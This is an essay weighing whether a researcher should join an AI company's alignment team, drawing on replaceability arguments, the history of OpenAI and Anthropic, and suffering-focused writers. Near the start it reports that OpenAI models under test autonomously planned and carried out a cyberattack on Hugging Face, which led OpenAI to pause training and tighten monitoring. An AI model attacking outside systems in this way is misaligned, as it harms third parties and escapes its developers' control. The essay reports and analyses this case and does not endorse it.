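OpenAI's next model, Astra, provides the clearest evidence for Dai's view. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office defines this as the ability to attack sophisticated cyber defences without a person specifying how. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a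 model specifically over cyber concerns.

By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to make Astra available soon, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

So leaders do sometimes wait, but in these cases the waits were short. It is also hard to know how much of each wait was due to safety, since a company may mention safety when its product is late for other reasons. OpenAI could withhold Astra's most dangerous abilities from most users and release the rest, so it didn't have to make those abilities safe for everyone. If companies can usually withhold dangerous abilities like this, an unsolved safety problem will delay them by much less than the time it takes to solve.

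Delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay powerful AI either, because the company can keep developing its next model in the meantime. The Astra case is more favourable to Dai on this point, because a visible problem held up development as well as a release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models under test had autonomously planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training of its most advanced models, including later versions of Astra, while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

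The cyberattack also illustrates a gap in Dai's argument, in which deployment is the deadline for solving safety problems. A catastrophe could begin while a company is still training or testing an AI, as one reader had pointed out. OpenAI's models attacked another company during testing, so keeping them from customers wouldn't have prevented the attack.

### Who solves a problem that blocks a release

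When a safety problem delays a valuable product, the company has a strong reason to pay someone to solve it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added protections against misuse and set up monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. If one of its researchers had declined to help, OpenAI could have moved someone from another project.

Suppose fifty people did this work over the 25 days and contributed equally. With one person fewer, and nobody to replace them, it would have taken about half a day longer. The real number may have been quite different, but one person's refusal would probably not have delayed Astra by much.

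This applies less to the field as a whole. OpenAI could act within weeks partly because it already knew how to train models to refuse requests, using methods that alignment researchers had spent years developing. If all those researchers had abstained, OpenAI might have had to wait much longer. It might also have released Astra with weaker safeguards, as Microsoft did with Bing's chatbot.

For an individual, replaceability weakens Dai's claim that work on legible problems does harm, but supports the advice to work on something else. If others would quickly solve a legible problem anyway, one more researcher neither speeds up the release much nor makes the AI much safer. But companies don't know that they need solutions to illegible problems and are unlikely to fund the work, so if a researcher turns it down, it may never get done.

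One reader thought AI safety researchers already understood this, and cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the talk, Shlegeris imagines a company that is close to deploying a transformative AI and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can. He then asks what research he could do now to improve its plan.

The reader suggested that the real disagreement is about which problems companies will notice in time. Many researchers who work on current AI systems expect companies to recognise today's neglected problems as the technology improves, and want solutions to be ready by then. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. By Dai's reasoning, having a solution ready also has a downside, because the company won't need to pause to look for one. If future pauses are as short as Astra's, though, this would remove only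 a few weeks of delay.

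## The view that a safety-focused company speeds up the whole field

One employee's refusal would hardly have delayed Astra, because OpenAI could have assigned someone else. A whole company can have a larger effect, since it competes with others and may change how fast they move. Critics say Anthropic has sped up the field in this way. The company began when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues and promised to put safety first.

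### Why people who fear AI build it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds the systems it worries about. Anthropic expects that some of the worst dangers may appear only in AI close to human ability. Safety methods such as debate work only on large models, so researchers can't test them on small ones. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on them may be the only way to show it.

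Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the most advanced models. To avoid speeding up the rest of the field, it generally didn't publish its capabilities research.

These are reasons for safety researchers to want access to advanced models, but they could also get that access by working for somebody else. The case for a separate company needs a further premise, which Anthropic gives in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News. The company says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones.

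OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google. In a 2015 email that became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

Both companies relied on a replaceability argument. The researcher's friend thinks another applicant would take her job, and the two groups of founders thought another company would build powerful AI. But only one person can hold a given job, while any number of companies can work at the frontier. Google kept going after OpenAI arrived, and OpenAI kept going after Anthropic arrived, so each founding added a competitor. The argument therefore doesn't justify founding a company just because powerful AI was coming anyway. The new company must also have little effect on when powerful AI arrives,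 or make it safer by enough to justify the lost time.

Some critics reject the premise that powerful AI is coming whether people like it or not. Samin, one of them, suggests in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that the companies' freedom to build it depends on most people not knowing about the risks. Another critic argues that a careful company will tend to oppose a slowdown, because it has to attract investors and staff. That prediction was at least partly wrong. By September 2026 Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

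### How one company hurries another

The best evidence that Anthropic hurried a rival is a June 2026 Reuters report on the launch of ChatGPT, published as The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. It cites four unnamed people familiar with the events. OpenAI had chat projects under way in 2022, and its officials at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. March was only a date that OpenAI had considered. If the account is right, though, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

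Even a company that cares nothing about catastrophic risks has reasons to hold a product back, such as bugs and security holes. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that competition makes companies more willing to release a product anyway. A company trying to beat a rival's model can't cut much of the training that makes its own model good, so it is more likely to save time by cutting safety tests or trials with users.

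A new company also gives investors another place to put their money and shows them that a challenger can catch up. In April 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million in a funding round led by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*). According to the documents for its stock market listing, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If Anthropic hadn't existed, some of that money would have gone to other AI companies, and some of its staff would have worked for them, though critics think its reputation for safety attracts people who would otherwise have stayed out of such work.

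Competition might also put investors off. bhauth (2024) points out in *Anthropic AI made the right call* that if OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a huge market. Several similar companies would have to compete on price, so each could expect less profit. This makes economic sense, but Anthropic's fundraising suggests that competition hasn't discouraged investors much.

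### An estimate of three to five months

In June 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which discussed building a successful, careful AI company as one approach. A critic in the comments guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought transformative AI three to five months closer. The critic offered this as a vague figure and expected the effect to grow.

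The estimate depends on OpenAI having few serious competitors. The critic thought Google hadn't been one for seven months. In the critic's view, without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer and later offered GPT-4 without add-ons such as plugins. Now it would have to compete with Anthropic's latest model, which could take in very long documents. Most of the estimated three to five months came from the critic's belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic.

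Reuters' account supports the critic's claim about ChatGPT but not about GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the month its officials had discussed for the joint launch.

Karnofsky doubted that releasing a product earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He thought that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have kept doing research and training larger models, and that the leading companies already had enough money to work at close to full speed. Like Christiano, he thought GPT-4 would have impressed investors anyway, though he allowed that the excitement starting earlier might have made some difference.

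The critic replied that releasing a model some months early would bring powerful AI forward by at least that long, because earlier investment, hiring and use of AI in AI research would compound. Karnofsky answered that starting all these things three months sooner would bring powerful AI forward by only three months, and this also applies to Conjecture's exponential curves. He seems right about a single early launch, but continuing rivalry is different because companies that keep pushing each other may work faster every month until powerful AI arrives.

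It isn't clear that Anthropic exerted that much pressure in 2023. When its Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 on a public leaderboard in March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison observed that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up (Willison 2024, *The king is dead*). The critic was right that OpenAI had few equals, but Anthropic wasn't one of them for most of that year.

The estimate of three to five months (13–22 weeks) also looks high beside estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano's is one to four weeks and Habryka's is 8–16, and Anthropic seems only to have changed the launch date. A few weeks is more plausible for those nine months, and even that assumes the rumours mattered as much as Reuters' sources think.

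Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company himself. But he did take the danger of acceleration seriously, and in mid-2022 it had made him considerably more negative about the idea of a careful AI company. He became less negative after ChatGPT came out, because the race had begun and another company could add less to it.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

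Anthropic's founders would probably have kept working on AI if they hadn't started a company. Several of them had led the training of GPT-3, so their departure may have slowed OpenAI's research. They also had to rebuild much of the same technology at Anthropic, which took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah. This answers the complaint that Anthropic added researchers to the field, but not the complaint that it put pressure on OpenAI.

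*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* treats Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic together as a probably significant speed-up. OpenAI's founding probably sped up AI more than Anthropic's did. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, few others were building language models on that scale, whereas by the time Anthropic had a chatbot, OpenAI was already preparing one. Still, Google had much of what it needed to build similar models and might have done so within a few years if OpenAI had not existed.

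Defenders of both companies also see some good in early releases. Karnofsky pointed out that if ChatGPT had come later, policymakers would have started paying attention later too. Laws take time to write and pass, however good the technology is, so the extra time might help governments more than companies. He thought people who were hopeful about regulation should weigh this benefit against the harm of the speed-up.

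### What happened when companies held back

Even if competition speeds up AI, restraint by one company may not slow its rivals. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it released the model in stages over the rest of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, made the public case for withholding it. In August, two recent computer science graduates released their own copy, a few months before OpenAI released the full version.

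Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, and by summer its roughly 50 staff were discussing whether to release it. Singh reports that some feared a successful launch would make other companies rush out their own chatbots. Amodei decided to wait. In February 2026, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that the decision had been very expensive commercially (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

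A few months is about the time between that summer and ChatGPT's launch in November. But Amodei's claim depends on whether a chatbot from a little-known company would have set off the same race, which is far from certain.

Amodei and the critic could both be right, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. Amodei's alternative is a world in which Anthropic released Claude in the summer, and the critic's is a world without Anthropic. The race could have started later than it would have in the first world but earlier than in the second.

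Anthropic later became less reluctant to lead. In 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In 2024 a participant in the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* asked whether Anthropic had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

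In April 2026 Anthropic again kept a model from the public, giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's own staff could still use it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of Anthropic's suggestion that Mythos had raised their productivity about fourfold. Even a much smaller gain, though, could speed up research inside the company while the public waited. OpenAI also made progress, and by August it had Astra. Astra might have arrived sooner if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it would have.

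In June, the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable, a public version of Mythos with safeguards, offline within days of its release, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Because Anthropic didn't choose the timing, a change in its rivals' plans would have been easier to interpret. But OpenAI was delaying GPT-5.6 that month while officials reviewed it, so it couldn't freely exploit Anthropic's absence or relax because of it. Nineteen days is also very little time for a company to change what it trains.

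In other episodes, companies reacted to competition rather than to restraint. Daily Sabah says that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic updated its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from Astra, three sources told The Straits Times, even though Amodei had just called for a slowdown. Rushing out a stronger model might bring powerful AI closer, though moving staff between projects doesn't necessarily do so.

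Anthropic now uses the replaceability argument to explain why it won't stop alone. In February 2026 it dropped a binding commitment to halt development if it couldn't make its AI safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2025 Karnofsky told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, and would find recruiting easier. Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that Anthropic will embed outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants the rest of its proposed slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

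The argument is stronger in 2026 than it was when Anthropic began, because several companies can now continue without Anthropic. In a footnote to his playbook, Karnofsky gives a rough idea of how quickly others could catch up. If effective computing power (which includes gains from better algorithms) grows fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources reaches the leader's present level in two years. A rival of similar size would need far less time. Karnofsky adds that even a delay of three or six months could be valuable for alignment.

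But a company can influence its rivals by example as well as by competition. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the research organisation GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment, but warned that many companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. Those companies may now drop similar commitments.

### Why employees' effects don't add up to the company's

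Dividing a company's effect on AI timelines by its headcount doesn't give the effect of one employee. Suppose Anthropic's existence in 2022 brought powerful AI forward by two weeks. With 50 staff, an equal share is about seven hours each. But if one of them had turned the job down, the other 49 would probably still have had a chatbot, and OpenAI would still have heard about it, so that person's refusal might not have changed the date.

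But adding up individual effects overstates the company's effect when the individuals are people it couldn't have done without. If Anthropic needed both Amodei and a particular early investor to start, either could have prevented the whole two-week speedup by refusing. Adding their effects gives four weeks, twice what the company caused.

An employee's effect also depends on where she would otherwise have worked. If she leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, Anthropic's gain is partly OpenAI's loss, and the field may move at nearly the same speed. The company's effect on its rivals isn't offset in this way, because it comes from adding a competitor. The researcher with the job offer could therefore accept every criticism of Anthropic's founding and still expect that joining it now, when it is much larger and has several strong rivals, would hardly change the date.

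## What suffering-focused writers say about joining or abstaining

Most of the suffering-focused writers who have discussed whether to join or abstain don't recommend abstaining. Their advice depends both on whether they think alignment reduces suffering and on whether they think companies would get it done without people like the researcher with the job offer. If her first concern were to reduce suffering, she might still find it easier to refuse, because she would be less sure that alignment helps and would probably want AI to arrive later.

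### Wanting slower AI without fighting for it

Tomasik argued in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that faster technological progress is probably bad on balance. Developers in a race build whatever will win, and an AI built in a hurry is less likely to have safeguards for any minds that might suffer inside its computations. With more time, groups with different values could work out compromises that suit them all. He imagined medieval people developing technology so fast that they came close to building AI. They would have grown wiser along the way but missed centuries of political and moral learning. He was particularly wary of speeding up computer hardware and artificial consciousness.

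But he wanted everyone to slow down together. If the people chasing breakthroughs kept up their pace while the rest of society stopped to think, the careful people would be less likely to win the race. This is a reason against only alignment researchers abstaining, since they are among the people in AI most inclined to stop and think.

Tomasik's 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk advised readers not to confront AI developers, lobby for restrictions on their research or otherwise try to slow them down, at least in the short term. He regarded developers as allies, because most of them don't want an uncontrolled AI either. He doubted that governments could fully control AI, since they have rarely given up a technology for ethical reasons. He also feared that alarm about AI would spread to the world's militaries, which might multiply the funding for unsafe AI by ten or even a hundred.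 He mainly wanted to affect the speed of AI by preventing such an arms race.

Much of this advice assumed plenty of time. Tomasik's median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away, and he didn't expect it within 50. He allowed 5–10 years to decide whether human-controlled AI was desirable at all, another 5–10 to win over AI researchers and 10–20 to lobby for safety funding. Even the fastest version of this plan would have taken until 2034. He thought many developers might eventually want government restrictions themselves. Now that Amodei has called for a slowdown, supporting one is less confrontational than it would have been in 2014, so one of Tomasik's reasons for holding back is weaker.

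### Why general alignment work scored four out of ten

In the same essay, Tomasik scored possible projects out of ten for their value to people who want to reduce suffering. He called the scores rough, subjective guesses. He gave ten both to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering and to safety work designed specifically to prevent suffering. He gave four to general work on controlling AI.

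Tomasik didn't mean the four as a warning. He thought that controlled AI was more likely to be good than bad, and that extra effort might have a large effect because few people had yet worked on the problem. His reservations were that controlling AI might increase suffering after all, and that the topic might become "a massive area of investment", because in theory everyone should care about it, including armies and companies with no altruistic aims. Far fewer people would pay for research into which kinds of AI cause the most suffering.

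The forecast about investment has proved much more accurate than the one about timing. Companies adopted RLHF because customers liked the results, and OpenAI paid for Astra's safeguards because it couldn't release the model without them.

It is less clear that the work Tomasik rated most highly can succeed. He hoped that researchers could design AI to "fail safe", so that it wouldn't spread suffering through space even if people lost control of it. For example, an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible might cause less suffering than one whose goal was to put a single paperclip on every planet. The second AI would have resources to spare, and might use them to run complex minds that checked whether it had met its goal. But Tomasik admitted that keeping an AI from colonising space looks about as hard as controlling it altogether. That difficulty may be one reason the work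 is neglected.

Tomasik was also sceptical about joining an AI company. He saw companies such as DeepMind as "ripples in a long-term wave" of progress and thought it naive to join one hoping to shape the AI that would take over the world. He thought influencing a company's staff would be worthwhile, but not vastly more so than influencing other powerful people. However, he thought safety work would matter most if AI arrived earlier and more abruptly than expected, so it deserved some investment even if that scenario was very unlikely. The scenario no longer looks so unlikely, since Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. By Tomasik's own reasoning, the case for joining is therefore stronger now than he concluded.

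In the essay's last section, Tomasik considered whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI safety. He thought they should stay out of it if further analysis showed that safety work would increase suffering. That would be a reason to abstain no matter how many other people were willing to do the work. But he thought it reasonably likely that the benefits would outweigh the risks, in which case the question was whether other projects were even better.

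Tomasik noted that AI safety already had several times as many brilliant altruists working on it as the reduction of far-future suffering did. AI safety would eventually need at least thousands of researchers and hundreds of thousands of programmers, far more than suffering-focused groups could supply. But people with many different values support AI safety, so helping with it is cooperative. He settled on a mixed strategy in which he would work mainly on questions specific to suffering and direct money to AI safety when good opportunities arose, while a few people with the right skills worked on safety itself.

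### Whether alignment reduces suffering

Tomasik had allowed up to ten years for deciding whether human-controlled AI was desirable, but ten years later the question was still open. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2024) reported that Tomasik saw a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would mean less suffering. Vinding used the figure to criticise people who talk as if the future will be good so long as humans stay in control.

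Lukas Gloor, a former researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is more hopeful. He argued in 2018 that alignment is probably good on suffering-focused views. In his view, an AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds whenever doing so helped its goals even slightly, whether to do its work, to simulate the history of evolution or to fight its rivals. An AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to prevent it. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or design its robots to be happy most of the time.

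Gloor worries most about a near miss, in which an AI's values are close to human ones but wrong in some important way. Such an AI might permanently adopt a definition of suffering that leaves out very simple digital minds and then create huge numbers of them, or it might faithfully serve rulers who hate some group of people. Even a fully aligned AI could face a danger that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because a rival AI might threaten to cause suffering unless the aligned AI gave up its resources.

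He therefore recommends that early systems let people correct them, and that developers not yet try to give an AI a complete set of human values. It may be safer to start with an AI of limited influence that makes the world more stable and gives everyone time to think. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they pay a lot. On this view, the researcher should care more about which alignment work the company wants her to do than about whether the job counts as alignment. Gloor was optimistic partly because robust designs appeal to almost everyone, but he expected less agreement if short timelines put researchers under pressure, as they now do.

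Michael St. Jules (2021) asked in an EA Forum post why anyone should expect safety work to lower s-risks on balance. Safety work that reduces s-risks usually makes human extinction less likely too. But if an AI killed everyone and had no interest in minds of any kind, the future might contain very little suffering. Preventing extinction keeps open other futures that could contain a great deal of it.

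Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared alignment to a game of darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. Some other parts of the board represent terrible outcomes, in which an AI cares about human concerns such as suffering but has got them wrong. A dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has no reason to create suffering. If developers would otherwise miss the board, helping them aim could make things worse.

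Byrnes thought developers would get AI close to alignment even without further safety work, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to follow their wishes, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. He expected the obvious methods to get close but fall short, so further safety work would mostly turn near misses into successes.

If he is right, replaceability affects whether alignment work is good as well as how much one person's share of it matters. A pessimist might prefer an indifferent AI to a half-aligned one, but abstaining wouldn't produce one. Companies would still do the cruder alignment work that makes their products usable, and the work that corrects its mistakes would be the most likely to go undone. The history of RLHF fits this account well, since Christiano and his critics agreed that companies would want it and disagreed about how soon they would have developed it.

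Byrnes acknowledged that his answer depends on how powerful AI works. With some designs, training could still produce an AI whose goals are unrelated to what its developers intended. St. Jules also objected that the danger might not end once an AI's values are near human ones. The closer they are, the more interested the AI may be in creating sentient beings, and the more of them could suffer.

Neither Byrnes nor St. Jules thought this settled the matter. Byrnes pointed out that some safety research looks harmless on any view, such as checking that a sign error in the code can't turn an AI that minimises suffering into one that maximises it. He thought most technical safety work was about as safe as this, while St. Jules thought much less of it was. St. Jules looked for a mix of projects whose risks would offset each other, and didn't conclude that people should abstain. Another participant,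 who had worked on AI safety, warned that people with careers in it are probably biased towards thinking it does good.

### An outright case against alignment

Andrew Sauer's *The case against AI alignment* goes much further, promising to oppose anything that makes alignment more likely. Sauer expects an unaligned AI to kill everyone because it has no interest in them, leaving nobody to suffer. He worries that an aligned AI would take an interest in people, because almost everyone has an enemy they would like to see suffer. Whoever controlled the AI could torment their enemies for as long as the stars supplied energy, or create trillions of digital minds to torment. Sauer therefore considers extinction the least horrible plausible outcome.

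Commenters replied that cruelty of this kind is rare. Governments increasingly punish torture, and powerful people today are more likely to try to prevent it than to take part. Most of Sauer's examples also show people excusing or ignoring suffering rather than wanting as much of it as possible. This weakens the argument only partly, because indifference alone can cause suffering on an enormous scale, as it does in factory farming.

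Sauer's claim that an unaligned AI would leave no one to suffer is also doubtful, because such an AI might find minds that suffer useful. Sauer answers that an aligned AI would then create them too. But by Gloor's reasoning, an AI that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid causing it, unlike an indifferent one.

Refusing to work on alignment might not help even if Sauer is right that alignment is harmful. Sauer's post barely considers who would do the work instead. If companies align their systems because customers demand it, one person's refusal won't stop them. A campaign against alignment would probably fail too, and it could backfire. One commenter warned that people worried about s-risks would lose the goodwill of others if they tried to get everyone killed. If aligned AI then arrived anyway, the people in charge of it would be less willing to listen to them about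 suffering. Gloor likewise says that people with suffering-focused views shouldn't increase the risk of extinction, and should look for ways of reducing suffering that others can support.

### Whether to push for a pause

Someone who wants AI to arrive later could turn down a job, which removes one researcher from one company, or campaign for a pause in AI development, which would slow every company. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but thinks it is unlikely to be among the best ways to reduce suffering. He finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and he considers other work more promising, such as safety research aimed at the worst outcomes and persuading more people to prioritize s-risks.

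Part of Vinding's reason is that he sees preventing horrific futures under human control as about as urgent as preventing them under AI control. A critic objected that stopping a superintelligent AI should come first because it could cause suffering on a much larger scale than humans could. This would be a good reply if the humans had no superintelligence, but Vinding is also worried about people who control a superintelligent AI, and they would have the same power.

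The critic's case is stronger for a lasting pause. Another participant worried that a pause would give more groups time to catch up, leading to several rival AI systems that might fight one another. The critic answered that a proper pause would include a worldwide taboo on such research, leaving very few people to do it. Such a taboo would deal with the problem, but it would be much harder to achieve than the temporary halt people usually have in mind.

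Vinding also argues that people who expect AI to dominate the future need not work on technical safety or AI governance. They could instead build a movement, save money for later or try to improve the values and institutions that will shape how people use AI. These options look best if he is right that a sudden transformation is unlikely. Savings, for example, are of little use if the important decisions come before anyone has spent them.

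*Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, a recent piece from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding co-founded, discusses the same choice. The case for focusing on AI is that it could lock in harmful values or create vast numbers of artificial minds that can suffer, and that people may still have a chance to prevent this. The case against includes doubts about how fast AI will transform the world and about alignment itself, which could make AI easier to misuse or produce an AI that pursues a good goal in a terrible way.

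Another objection is that AI already gets intense attention, so a small group of altruists may add little to what economic and strategic pressures will bring about anyway. As a compromise, the Center suggests taking AI seriously without letting it crowd out everything else, and favouring neglected topics such as artificial suffering, cooperation between AI systems and worst-case safety. It also recommends building a community of people who work on AI governance with suffering in mind. People can follow this advice without a firm view on whether ordinary alignment work does good.

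### The argument from neglectedness

These recommendations assume that a person usually adds more to a field with few people in it. Dawn Drescher makes the case most directly in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, estimating that perhaps a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment. If progress in each field grows with the square root of the number of people, as in Christiano's illustration, one more person would add about three times as much to the smaller field. If progress grows with the logarithm instead, so that returns diminish faster, one more person would add ten times as much. Both figures assume that the two fields are otherwise equally easy to advance.

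Drescher thinks s-risks are easier to reduce because preventing them means avoiding a limited set of terrible outcomes, just as a shooter finds it much easier to avoid hitting people nearby than to hit the centre of the target. Drescher expects many of these outcomes to come from conflict between AI systems. Since both sides lose by fighting, they would have reason to adopt any method that made a bargain safe, much as traders who don't trust each other can use escrow.

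Gloor is less confident. To reduce s-risks, people have to predict how powerful AI systems will behave in a world they have already transformed, which is further ahead than alignment researchers need to look. He thinks the most promising approach is to influence the goals and decision-making of the first such systems, because an AI's goals are likely to last even when its surroundings change. For example, developers might avoid training an AI in ways that make it spiteful.

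This approach requires much the same skills as alignment. Gloor has since argued that alignment researchers are best placed to do it, because the s-risk community has historically not specialised in how advanced AI systems work. Drescher would rather leave alignment researchers where they are and recruit people from outside both fields. If Gloor is right about the skills, the researcher might have a good reason to take the alignment job for a few years even if she cared only about s-risks, since she could learn the skills that the neglected work requires.

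The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) has itself moved into this kind of research. It sought $400,000 in donations and planned to hire one to three researchers to expand its experiments on the personas that AI models adopt. It was also developing ways to check whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make them worse. One more researcher would be a large addition to a team of that size. But if the Center had more good candidates than money, it would fill the post without her, just as her friend expects the AI company to do. Even a neglected field can have plenty of applicants for each post, and then a donation may help more than another application.

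Gloor also argues from replaceability that an individual's alignment work probably has only a small effect on s-risks, whether good or bad, because companies would try to align their AI even if every altruist stopped helping. Work aimed directly at s-risks should have a larger effect. The easier a researcher is to replace, the less she slows AI just by refusing alignment work, and the more depends on what she does instead. She may do a lot of good by working on a problem that companies won't pay anyone to solve, even if the AI company fills her post immediately.

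## Whether someone else would do the work

The researcher's friend thinks that if she turns down the alignment job, the company will hire another applicant. But the company might not find anyone suitable, or it might hire someone who leaves another alignment job empty. Even if the field ended up one researcher short, someone elsewhere might make the discoveries she would have made. Labour economics helps predict whether the field would lose a researcher, and research on how scientists make discoveries helps predict whether others would make hers.

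### From one replacement to a chain of them

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire somebody else. If it is good at choosing staff, the replacement would be slightly worse than Sophie and might save nine lives a week. By taking the job, Sophie would then save one additional life a week.

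MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie is offered an engineering job at a petrochemical company. Someone else would take it if she didn't, so accepting it makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. The friend's argument about the alignment job has the same structure, but the friend assumes that more would happen anyway than MacAskill did. In a rough calculation comparing careers, he assumed that only half the benefit of a charity job would happen without the person who took it. He also noted that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than his example, but set the complications aside because they didn't affect his philosophical point.

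In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd called the comparison between a person and their replacement the Simple Analysis. He objected that the replacement would otherwise have had another job. Somebody else then takes that job and leaves a third one open, and so on. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects of every step in the chain.

The Simple Analysis can greatly understate the loss. Suppose the researcher would do ten units of useful alignment work a year at the company, and her replacement would do nine. Under the Simple Analysis, the loss is one unit. But the replacement may come from a university, where he was doing eight units a year and his successor does seven. If that successor was doing six units at a non-profit that can't replace her, the total loss is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 units, even though the company filled its post. If the non-profit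 instead hires a graduate who does five units and would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the total loss is three units.

So the friend may be right that the company would find someone else, but wrong about the effect on the field. The number of alignment researchers depends on how the chain of replacements ends. It also depends on the researcher's next job, because if she takes another alignment post, she will displace someone there.

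### How many posts one person adds

Economists can estimate how these chains end on average, though nobody can trace them in advance. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan considered how many extra jobs of a given kind result when one more person becomes available to do them.

The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. If pay falls by 1%, employers increase the number of posts by e_d per cent, and the number of people willing to do the work falls by e_s per cent. Suppose N people have jobs of this kind when one more joins them. The extra competition lowers pay by a tiny fraction, x. Employers respond by creating e_d × N × x posts, while e_s × N × x people leave for other kinds of work. The number of extra posts must equal the one newcomer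 minus the people who leave:

e_d × N × x = 1 − e_s × N × x

This gives N × x = 1 / (e_s + e_d), so the number of extra posts is:

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

If e_d is 1 and e_s is 3, the newcomer adds 1/4 of a post, so for every four people who join, three others go elsewhere. If e_d is 3 and e_s is 1, the newcomer adds 3/4 of a post. In each case, a refusal removes the same fraction of a post on average.

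One person's decision can affect how many people employers hire. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that a firm may ignore a change too small to be worth adjusting to, but firms do respond to large changes, which are made up of individual decisions. If a thousand newcomers would alter hiring, each of them has on average a thousandth of that effect. Most refusals will therefore make no difference, and a few will each make a difference of one whole post.

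O'Keeffe-O'Donovan offers tentative ranges for several kinds of job:

| Kind of job | What happens when one more person enters | Extra posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a fixed number of places, such as medical training in the UK | Someone else misses out on a place | About 0 |
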